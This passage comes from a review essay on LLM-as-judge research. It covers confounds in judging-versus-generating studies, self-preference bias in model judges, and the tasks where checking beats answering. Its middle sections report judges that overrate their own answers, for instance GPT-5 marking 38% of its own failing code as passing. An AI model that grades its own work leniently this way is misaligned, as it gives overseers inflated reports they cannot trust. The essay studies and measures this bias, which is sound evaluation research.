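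West and colleagues partly avoided the problem in a second test, in which models answered questions about passages they had just written. Sun and colleagues added material from ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions released in December 2024, after or close to the training cutoffs of several of the models. The models did about as well on this material as on the older benchmarks. This eases the concern about memorised solutions more than the concern about memorised questions, because the problems in this material came from GSM8K and MATH, which date from 2021.

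The passages that Bandyopadhyay supplied with each question only partly control for what a model already knows. The benchmarks include SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA, which are old and draw on Wikipedia, so a model may know some of the answers without reading the passage. New questions are a stronger control. In *MathDuels* (2026), models write problems for one another, so new questions can always be added.

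### Position, length and format

Judges react to features that don't bear on whether an answer is right. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that found biases related to an answer's position and length.

Position bias can distort the comparison when a judge picks from a list. Suppose a judge chooses the first option regardless of its content on 30% of questions, and otherwise picks correctly 70% of the time. If the order is random, its success rate on mixed pairs falls to 64%, and Model A's gain falls from 9.6 to 6.7 points. Shuffling turns position bias into noise that pulls the gap towards zero. Without shuffling, the bias could push the gap either way, depending on where the right answers appear in the list.

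A model choosing between answers may favor one because of its position. Jiang and colleagues presented the answers in random order, and reordering them hardly changed the results. Asking two LLaMA-2 chat models to score each answer separately also made little difference. Lin and colleagues avoided position effects by using single answers throughout, but models judging single answers tend to accept too many, a bias that a forced choice removes. Running each pair in both orders keeps the forced choice and exposes any preference for a position.

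Longer outputs can score higher without being better. Jiang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a model revised its own work using its own feedback. In one task, which required a sentence containing a list of keywords, the revisions mostly made the sentence longer, and the score kept rising even when the model ignored the feedback. Across five tasks, the models preferred the revised version only about 54% of the time.

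Tone has a measurable effect too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents tests of judges on answers with added words of confidence or doubt. Llama 3 70B marked 1,000 of GPT-4's trivia answers, of which 844 were right:

| Wording of the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| With words of doubt | 80.0% | 82.7% |
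| With words of confidence | 92.3% | 82.7% |

Words of doubt in otherwise identical answers reduced the judge's overall accuracy from 91.2% to 80.4%. A generator that hedges would therefore lower its judge's score without changing the substance of its answers.

Judges can also identify wrong answers by their style instead of finding the errors. This might have happened with Sun and colleagues' control set, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote its wrong solutions. The researchers had the model write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of them, so style was not the main reason for their success.

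When a program can't read a verdict, Jiang and colleagues give it the worst candidate's score. This rule matters most for LLaMA-2 7B on TriviaQA, where 25.8% of verdicts were unreadable and the gap was −16.9 points. If those verdicts fell on typical questions, the rule lowered the score by at most 0.258 × 37.1 = 9.6 points compared with a random pick, and the other 7 points or more came from bad choices that the program could read.

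When the researchers asked the same model to write out its chosen answer instead of a number, the gap shrank to −7.8 points. The share of unreadable verdicts rose slightly, to 28.0%, so the scoring rule alone could now account for the whole gap. The study's most negative result therefore depends heavily on the reply format.

Discarding unreadable verdicts can inflate the measured accuracy of a judge that produces them mainly on hard questions. Replacing them with a random pick is neutral, and a user with no usable verdict would have to do the same. A study should report how often each model gives unreadable verdicts, because a low average can hide one model that does so a quarter of the time.

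### Mistakes in the ground truth

Random marking errors shrink a measured gap but don't reverse it. If markers mislabel 5% of answers at random, Model A's accuracy appears to rise from 59.0% to 67.6% instead of from 60% to 69.6%. Its measured gain is 8.6 points, a tenth less than the true gain.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the marker are more dangerous, because the judge gets credit for them. Two of Jiang and colleagues' four tests used models as markers. GPT-4 scored the MT-Bench answers, and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models decided whether the TruthfulQA answers were truthful and informative. GPT-4 did not mark itself, but GPT-3.5 may still share some of its biases.

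Human graders also make debatable judgments. In an example from West and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a story in which two friends build the framework, walls and roof of a house while a third handles the plumbing. Asked whether the plumbing came before or after the walls and roof, GPT-4 replied that the story suggested it came after. The researchers counted this as an error because builders typically install plumbing before the walls. The story doesn't settle the order, so the grade depends on whether the question is about the story or about building.

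In *MathDuels*, whenever a model's answer differs from the reference, a verifier checks whether the problem has a single well-defined solution and picks the correct answer from the candidates. The benchmark then replaces the reference or drops the problem. This catches many faulty questions, but not those where every solver makes the same mistake as the question's author. If the verifier is a model, its errors also enter the ground truth. Expert marking, as in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark, avoids this but is expensive.

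### Too few questions to see a gap

A small gap can also disappear into chance. To compare a model's random answers with its chosen ones, Jiang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose outcome changes:

z = (questions gained − questions lost) / √(questions gained + questions lost)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. Suppose judging changes the outcome on 8% of them, about 105 questions, turning 59 wrong answers into right ones and 46 right answers into wrong ones. The gap is 13 questions, or one percentage point, and z is 13/√105, about 1.3. This is below the usual one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645, so the result is not significant.

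With the same proportions, the test would need about 2,200 questions to reach that threshold. Even then, a real one-point advantage would be significant only about half the time, because the measured gap varies from sample to sample. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 5,000 questions. With 1,319 questions the chance is about 36%, so failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists.

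TriviaQA's 17,944 questions should be enough to detect small gains, but some of the published p-values look too high. LLaMA-3 70B rose from 64.2% to 65.3%, a net gain of about 197 questions, with a reported p-value of 0.09. At those accuracies, the outcome could have changed on at most about 12,650 questions. Even in that extreme case, z would be 1.75 and the p-value 0.04. Either the test used fewer questions than the study lists or the calculation was wrong. A few of the 54 comparisons that showed no significant advantage for judging may therefore have one, though the gains would still be small.

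Splitting the data leaves fewer questions behind each score, so chance affects the scores more. Lin and colleagues scored each judge separately on the questions it had answered incorrectly. On the GSM8K questions they had missed, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 0 and Mistral Large 2 had 90.9, but strong models miss so few of these questions that the difference reflects only a handful of verdicts. A confidence interval around each gap would show how much of it could be due to chance, and would distinguish a gap that is truly near zero from one that the test was too small to detect.

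### Directions and controls

| Confound | Effect on the measured gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong answers | Raises it if they are silly, lowers it if they are built to mislead | Use the model's own answers, or one fixed set for all judges |
| Judge sees the reasoning | Either way | Mark the judge on the question it was asked; test with and without the reasoning |
| Judge solves the question again | Raises it where the model can solve the question, lowers it elsewhere | Compare with a majority vote on the same number of attempts |
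| Unequal computation | Raises it if judging gets more, lowers it if the verdict must be quick | Equal budgets, or report the cost of each role |
| Questions seen in training | Shrinks it in best-of-N tests | New questions |
| Position | Shrinks it if the order is random, otherwise either way | Run both orders |
| Length, tone and style | Either way | Match the wording of right and wrong answers |
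| Unreadable verdicts | Lowers it if they get the worst score, can raise it if discarded | Replace with a random pick and report the rate |
| Errors in the ground truth | Shrinks it if random, raises it if the judge shares them | Independent checks of disputed answers |
| Too few questions | Hides small gaps | Report an interval and the number of changed outcomes |

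## Do models favour their own answers when they judge?

Many models favour their own answers when they judge, but some rate them too low. Much of what researchers first took for favouritism came from judges that could not tell which answer was better. Self-preference means that a model rates its own answers higher than their quality warrants, which is hard to measure because it requires knowing how good the answers are. If a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's nine times out of ten, its answers may be better that often.

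### Separating bias from quality

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) reported that models comparing news summaries tended to favour their own, and that models better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that early tests of this kind did not separate self-preference from the quality of the answers.

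One remedy is to ask outsiders. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three models that took no other part in the test vote on each pair of answers, and compared their verdicts with the judge's:

DBG score = judge's win rate by its own verdicts − judge's win rate by the outsiders' verdicts

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 52.3% of 500 open-ended requests. Outside judges preferred Qwen's answers on 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers on 50.0% of the same pairs, would suggest mild self-preference instead.

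The reasoning behind the score is that a judge adds a hidden bonus to its own answers. If δ is the true difference in quality between the two answers and b is the bonus, then

DBG = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

where σ converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning. The same bonus has less effect on lopsided pairs. A bonus that raises an even chance to 60% raises a 90% chance only to 93%, so a small DBG score for a much stronger model can hide a sizeable bonus.

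The outside judges' choices are only a proxy for true quality. In a check on 100 requests, these judges picked the same winner as human annotators 74% of the time, and the two groups' overall win rates differed by three points. A DBG score of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

### Guessing can look like self-preference

Chen and colleagues found much less bias in larger models, but a judge can have a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. A judge that picks at random gives itself half of the wins, so if its answers deserve to win one time in ten, its DBG score is 40 points.

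Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this. They take only the requests on which the judge's own answer is the worse of the two and record how often it votes for that answer anyway. They then replace it with another model's answer that is also worse than the same rival answer, and ask again:

self-preference = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

On the answers that Chen and colleagues had released, this control reverses the trend with size.

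| Qwen2.5 model, by parameters | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest models were close to guessing and did not favour their own answers or anyone else's. As models got larger, they made fewer mistakes, but a growing share of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

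The team re-ran four earlier studies in this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty. That figure is less damning than it sounds because the original measure counts every vote a judge gives to its own worse answer, including ordinary errors. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance under the control, but the rest still showed some bias.

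The control also has a weakness, because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. A model's own mistake is by definition one it found plausible.

### Tasks that a program can check

Programs can settle which answers are wrong, which removes the need for outside opinions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The tests themselves supplied the truth. The researchers then looked only at failed tests and divided two false positive rates:

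ratio = FPR on the judge's own answers / average FPR on answers from unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient towards everybody also gets 1, since its leniency appears in both rates.

| Judge | Its own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
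| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is large partly because it was very good at catching other models' failures. Gemma 3 27B had almost no self-preference but was a much worse judge, since it missed about half of all failures.

A stronger model's bugs may also be harder to spot. GPT-5 passed 94% of the tests, and its few failures were concentrated in programs that all the judges found difficult. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. Each comparison covers fewer than 250 tests, so the exact values are uncertain, but harder bugs do not seem to explain the whole effect.

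The bias was much smaller on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Most ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were significantly above 1. Results were mixed on medical conversations from HealthBench. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of over 4 points out of 100 compared with a panel of judges, while two Llama 4 models were stricter with themselves than with others.

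### Matching answers of equal quality

Open-ended questions have no program to check them, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about the same quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20 models under test, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then chose between its own answer and an equal one, twice, with the order swapped:

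self-preference = share of pairs where it picks its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs of equal answers by two other models. The researchers name one of the two as the target in advance and count how often the judge picks it both times.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders 74.1% of the time, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, 22.9 percentage points below its baseline of 42.2%. Seven of the 20 models often failed to identify the better answer even when the two were at least 2.5 points apart. Without those seven, six models favoured their own answers and four disfavoured them.

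Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, but it does not. The formula counts every outside pair in both directions, with each answer taking a turn as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. This corrects for judges whose choices change with the order, but a model that writes long answers and also prefers them would still appear to favour its own.

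Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places out of eight on average. The bias was about half as large, 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

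This design controls for the quality of the answer, because every model ranks the same text, but not for differences in medical opinion. A model that favours a certain treatment will recommend it when it writes answers and reward it when it judges them, and the comparison with seven other models cannot show whether that preference is mistaken.

### Why a judge might favour its own answers

Panickssery and colleagues' results suggested that models favour their own answers because they recognise them, and later evidence partly supports this. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models to say whether each piece of work was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. But the preference could instead cause the apparent recognition, because a judge may claim a program as its own when the code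 looks right to it. Ansari and colleagues found that showing the name of the model behind each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, which is surprising if knowing the author causes the bias.

Another explanation is familiarity. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability, and a model's own writing usually fits that description. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single "attractive" style, and the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting also hides which model wrote each answer, so the result supports self-recognition equally well.

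Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by comparing only texts with similar perplexity. In the least surprising quarter of LiveCodeBench programs, the ratio was still 1.48, so familiarity alone can't explain the bias on code. In the same quarter, the ratios were 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval, so there was little bias to explain.

A judge may also repeat a mistake it made as a generator. If a model misreads a programming problem, it writes the wrong program, and if it misreads the problem the same way when judging, the program looks correct. This can happen even if the model doesn't recognise its own answer or prefer familiar wording.

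The results for GPT-oss-120B fit this account. It passed about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests, compared with 20% of its own and 3% of those from unrelated models. Favouring only its own answers would not explain its greater leniency towards a related model, though a shared family style could also have played a part. Judges from different families also share mistakes. On tests that every generator had failed, the largest judges from five families agreed more often than chance about which failures to pass.

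Shared mistakes also affect how to interpret Roytburg and colleagues' control. If the substitute answer contains the same mistake as the judge's own, the judge will accept both, and the subtraction removes the effect. The remaining bias is closer to a preference for an answer because the judge wrote it, but accepting shared mistakes still makes the model a poor judge of its own work.

Finally, a judge may respond to being told who wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this on selections from a fixed list, which have no prose style. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from the same 200 one-sentence descriptions, and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, five times better than chance, so the models' choices differed in recognisable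 ways.

When the models scored these selections from 1 to 7 without labels, seven of the ten gave their own a higher average score. Adjusted for each selector's quality and each judge's severity, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 without two judges that gave nearly every selection the same few scores.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges showed this difference. Compared with their scores without labels, six of them gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's.

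A repeat of the experiment with research proposals, scored from 1 to 10, gave a smaller shift of 0.20 points in the overall score. The label lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so it does not raise every score.

Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, since the models' typical choices should have felt familiar, yet the models did not favour them in the blind test. The evidence is limited, because removing the prose also removed the words that were supposed to feel familiar. The label result is firmer, and it matters for any test whose prompt asks a model to review "your previous answer".

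### Judges from the same family and from other families

If shared mistakes and habits are the problem, a judge should do better on answers from a model unlike itself. Lu and colleagues tested this by having models verify their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. They treated the base and further-trained versions of a model line as separate families because they behave so differently.

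Self-verification brought the smallest gains, as in the earlier results, and verification by a model from another family usually brought the largest. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained a little.

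The researchers tested whether resemblance was responsible by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists from two models were. They compared 12 models, in 24 pairings within families and 108 across them. The more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Verifier gain fell as resemblance rose in the pairings across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

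Part of the cross-family advantage may come from differences in generator accuracy. A strong model that checks itself has few errors to catch, while the cross-family average includes weaker generators that make many. In the earlier example, Model A's judge had a verifier gain of 13.0 points with a generator that was right 60% of the time. The gain would be only 4.2 points if the generator were right 90% of the time. The comparison would be cleaner if the generators in all three arrangements were equally accurate.

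Similar models also tend to be similarly strong, and a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot. The link between similarity and false acceptance is therefore good evidence that similar models are more likely to accept each other's wrong answers, but weaker evidence that the similarity is the cause.

### What self-preference does to a measured gap

The effect depends on which answers the judge compares. Suppose a judge gives right answers 7 points and wrong answers 5, accepts any answer that scores at least 6, and adds 3 points to its own answers.

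| Answer | Score without the bonus | Score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, right | 7 | 10 |
| Its own, wrong | 5 | 8 |
| Another model's, right | 7 | 7 |
| Another model's, wrong | 5 | 5 |

When the judge picks between two of its own answers, it chooses the right one with or without the bonus, because the bonus raises both scores by the same amount. If the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, best-of-2 selection raises its accuracy to 84% either way, so the GD gap is still 24 points.

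The bonus changes yes-or-no verdicts. Without it, every verdict is right, and judging beats answering by 40 points. With it, the judge accepts all of its own answers, so its verdicts are right 60% of the time and the gap is zero, even though it still ranks the answers perfectly. A study of single verdicts could therefore find no advantage for judging while a best-of-N study of the same model finds a large one.

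Self-preference distorts judgments most when a model compares its own answers with other models' answers. A judge that gives its own wrong answer 8 points and another model's right answer 7 will prefer the wrong one. This bias may have affected West and colleagues' test, in which GPT-4 had to choose between human summaries and its own faulty ones. Pombal and colleagues found the bias significantly more severe in head-to-head comparisons than when judges marked answers separately.

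A best-of-N gap is therefore reliable only if the judge is equally lenient towards all of a model's answers, and it may not be. If a model makes the same mistake in six of eight attempts and answers correctly in the other two, the mistake is its more typical answer. A judge that favours answers resembling its own reasoning could raise the mistake's score more than the right answer's, which would shrink the gap or even make it negative. The link that Lu and colleagues found between resemblance and false acceptance makes this plausible, although they compared different models, not different answers from one model.

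If the judge outputs "yes" for every answer, best-of-N selection on yes-or-no verdicts becomes random. Scores based on the probability of "yes", such as those Saunders and colleagues used, still rank the answers unless the probabilities all round to 1.

### Reducing the bias

Using several judges gives the largest measured reduction in self-preference. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among five judges from different families, though such a vote can't remove mistakes that most of the judges share. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 alone to 4.2 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, where there was less bias to begin with, none of the reductions was significant.

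Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than 20% on average.

Training two models on the same data also reduced their DBG scores. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.1 and 1.1 points after Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on one set of conversations, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for versions that their developers had trained separately. This may only hide the problem, because there is less difference in style between the answers of two models that write alike, and both could still favour their shared style over a third model's.

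More reasoning doesn't seem to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on IFEval when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roytburg and colleagues saw little evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

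## On which tasks is judging easier than generating?

Judging helps most on puzzles and mathematics, where a judge can test an answer in small steps. It hardly helps when a model chooses among its own answers to factual questions, although a model can learn to recognise a fact before it can produce it. The best models judge research proposals, which have no answer key, only slightly better than chance.

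Four properties of a task could make judging the easier job:

- The judge can check the answer step by step without finding it again.
- Judging does not depend on the same stored fact as answering.
- The question itself fixes what counts as success.
- Wrong answers look different from right ones.

A Sudoku has all four, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Other tasks have only some of them.

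### Trivia, school maths and Sudoku

Song and colleagues expected judging to be useless on Natural Questions, a set of 3,610 factual questions. Answering such a question depends on whether the model learned the fact in training, and they reasoned that checking an answer does too. They measured the gain in accuracy from filtering a model's answers by its own scores. The table shows this gain in brackets, in percentage points, for four sizes of Qwen-2, a line of open models from Alibaba.

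| Parameters | Natural Questions | GSM8K (school maths) | 4-by-4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6.5% (−0.1) | 26.2% (+3.4) | 0.7% (−0.1) |
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% (0.0) | 48.8% (+5.3) | 0.6% (0.0) |
| 7 billion | 29.1% (+0.8) | 76.4% (+4.7) | 2.1% (−0.1) |
| 72 billion | 41.5% (+0.3) | 81.7% (+2.4) | 8.8% (+17.0) |

For the first two tasks, the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, and the filter kept the highest-scoring fifth of the answers. The procedure was the same, so the contrast between trivia and maths comes from the questions. Other model families gave similar results on trivia. Across 21 models, the largest gain was 0.8 points and the largest loss was 2.3. Jiang and colleagues had also found an average gap near zero on TriviaQA.

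These results fit the idea that judging a fact requires knowing it, but they could also arise if the models got most questions either always right or always wrong, leaving little room for improvement. The average accuracies that Song and colleagues published for Natural Questions do not show how often a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question.

Judging should be easier than generating in Sudoku, because a player must fill a grid so that no digit repeats in any row, column or box, while a judge only has to look for repeats. On 288 small puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%. If all its answers are treated as one pool, these accuracies imply that the filter kept correct grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones. The same calculation for this model gives 1.2 on GSM8K and 1.01 on Natural Questions.

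Smaller models gained nothing, and size alone was not enough. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.7% to 7.2%, but its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. None of the grids that Llama 2 70B accepted was right. Although the check is easy in principle, a model must still read 12 groups of four digits without a mistake and compare the grid with the original puzzle.

Song and colleagues suggest, as a guess made after seeing the results, that small models could filter maths answers but not Sudoku grids because their training data contained many worked checks of mathematics and few of Sudoku. They also give the usual theoretical reason for expecting a gap, that solving Sudoku becomes enormously harder as the grid grows while checking does not. This has little bearing on a 4-by-4 grid, which has only 288 valid arrangements.

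### Puzzles that are easy to solve

Lu and colleagues measured verifier gain on nine datasets, which fell into two groups.

| Larger gains | Smaller gains |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | CSQA (common sense) |
| AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (PhD-level science) |
| 3-SAT | MMLU, science and technology subjects |
| 9-by-9 Sudoku | MMLU, social sciences |
| | Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices |

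The left-hand group had larger gains whether a model judged its own answers, answers from its own family or answers from another family, but gains from judging its own answers were small on every task. Lu and colleagues conclude that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it, and the results on Natural Questions agree with this.

Lu and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, explain the gains on puzzles by the theoretical difficulty of solving them, but these puzzles are too easy for that to matter. Each Sudoku had only 12 blanks out of 81 cells, so many blanks can be filled with the only digit missing from their row. Checking the finished grid means reading 27 groups of nine digits, which may well be more work than filling it in. The 3-SAT problems had between two and eight conditions, and a random guess satisfies five such conditions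 about half the time. In the paper's printed example, all six conditions contain the variable d, so setting d to true solves the problem.

A better explanation is that a judge can test these answers piece by piece. In 3-SAT, each condition is quick to check, and answers to many school maths problems can be checked the same way. If a solution to the earlier vehicle problem gives 20 trucks and 40 cars, the judge can confirm that they add up to 60 and that 40 is twice 20, without solving any equation.

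Matrix multiplication has exact answers that a program can mark, yet its results resembled those of a knowledge test. Each of the 16 numbers in the product is a sum of four smaller products, so working out the answer takes 64 multiplications. A judge that recomputes the numbers can reject an answer after finding one error, but must check all 16 before accepting it. Lu and colleagues conclude that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut like the one for Sudoku.

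A shortcut exists, although it saves less. For the matrices A and B in their printed example, the rows of B add up to 8, −1, −4 and 5. Multiplying these sums by the matching entries in the first row of A (0, 1, 1, 4) and adding the results gives 0 − 1 − 4 + 20 = 15, so the first row of the correct product must add up to 15. Checking all four rows this way takes 16 multiplications instead of 64. The check misses errors that cancel out within a row, but repeating it with random selections of columns makes such misses rare. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this kind of check in the 1970s.

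If the judges had used this check, matrix multiplication might have joined the left-hand group. This is speculation, because Lu and colleagues do not report how their judges checked the products, but it is consistent with the small models' failure to check Sudoku grids. The gap depends on the checks a model performs, so a quick method helps only if the model uses it.

Question format may also explain part of the difference. All four knowledge datasets are multiple-choice tests with wrong options written to be tempting, while the wrong answers in the other five are the models' own mistakes. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because matrix multiplication is not multiple-choice and still had small gains.

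### How a gap on facts arises

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap, because "better at judging than generating" has a different cause in each.

| Kind | Example | Why judging might be easier | How well researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Recognising a name one can't recall | Recognition takes less exposure to the fact than recall | Exactly, and they can trace it to particular training data |
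| Computational | Checking a Sudoku | Checking takes fewer steps than finding | Exactly, but the skill comes from scattered training data |
| Aesthetic | Admiring Shakespeare without being able to write like him | Taste can run ahead of skill | Poorly, because people disagree about quality |

Nobody knows how often a commercial model saw a given fact in training, so the team invented 150 facts, for example that a substance named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and fine-tuned eight open models on them, two sizes from each of four families. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. The training data included no questions in these forms.

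In every model family, the models learned to judge a fact before they could produce it. For a time, their judgments were well above chance but their answers were nearly always wrong. Further training closed the gap in most models, but Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller ones, had a gap throughout. The training loss fell smoothly over the same period, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the gap.

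Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and leveled off higher. Larger models kept more of their ability to judge.

This qualifies the result on Natural Questions without contradicting it. Song and colleagues measured whether a model can pick out the right answer among its own attempts. A model that recognises Hoibalbali but never writes the name has no right attempt to pick, so it gains nothing from filtering, however well it judges. The same model shows a large gap in Davidson and colleagues' test because the researchers supply the right answer. This kind of recognition would help a user who already has a candidate answer, or a system that takes candidates from a search engine or a stronger model.

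The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data is secret. They used records from 2002 to 2024 that get different amounts of coverage: S&P 500 closing prices, NBA basketball scores, and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery. For older events, the models could often neither produce nor judge the value. For somewhat newer ones they could judge but not produce it, and for recent ones they could do both. Well-covered records reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. More reasoning barely changed the accuracy of either the answers or the judgments, as one would expect if accuracy is limited by what the model has stored.

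These gaps need correcting for guessing. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score when shown it 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its average judging accuracy was therefore 84%, 34 points above its generation accuracy. But a model that knew exactly half of the scores and guessed yes or no on the rest would average 75% at judging. Only the remaining nine points suggest that GPT-5.4 recognised scores it couldn't produce, and some of those may come from partial knowledge, such as which team won.

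Judging can be harder than generating when facts change. When the researchers retrained the models on a new cure for the same disease, the models began to answer with the new cure and stopped giving the old one, but as judges they accepted both. A model that always did this would answer every question correctly but score 50% when asked to tell the current cure from the old one, because it would never reject the old one. The new training sentences did not include a statement that the old cure was wrong, and news reports rarely include one either.

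Davidson and colleagues found a milder version in the commercial models, using the weekly Billboard Hot 100 chart of popular songs. They asked the models whether a song held a certain rank in a certain week, always naming a wrong song. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more often than a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later, and the difference faded for songs from about five weeks away. Since the date and the rank were the same in both cases, the result shows that a wrong answer is harder to reject when it is right for a nearby week.

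The experiments used only invented facts, stated in short, clean sentences, which the models learned after their main training. The team expects real text, where facts are less explicit, to produce wider gaps, but did not test this.

### Saying the appropriate thing

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on pragmatics, the part of language use that concerns what is appropriate to say in context. Both the answers and the checks took only a word or two. For example, the question "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a good reply corrects the assumption. Each model acted as a speaker, producing a reply or a missing word, and as a listener, judging one. Many did better as listeners, though the evidence for this was stronger on some of the three tasks than on others.

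On the questions with false assumptions, which were about German politics, the comparison favours the listener. The speaker received only the question and had to notice the false assumption without help, while the listener's prompt stated the assumption and asked whether a reply had accepted it, rejected it or left it unclear. Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in 2% of its own replies on one dataset and was right as a listener just over 30% of the time, which is about what random guessing among the three labels would achieve.

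A second experiment compares the roles more evenly. German speakers say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because there is only one. As speaker, the model chose between two given words to fill a gap in a sentence. As listener, it marked a finished sentence as appropriate or not. Both roles have two options, so guessing would score 50% in each. Qwen3-14B scored 56 points higher as a listener, Qwen3-8B 39 points higher and Mistral-7B 36 points higher.

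GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse, filling every gap correctly but scoring 14 and 18 points lower in accuracy as listeners. One possible reason is that the speaker sees both words and only has to prefer one, while the listener sees a single sentence and has to decide whether it is odd enough to reject. "A sun rose over the village" is grammatical, so a lenient judge could accept it.

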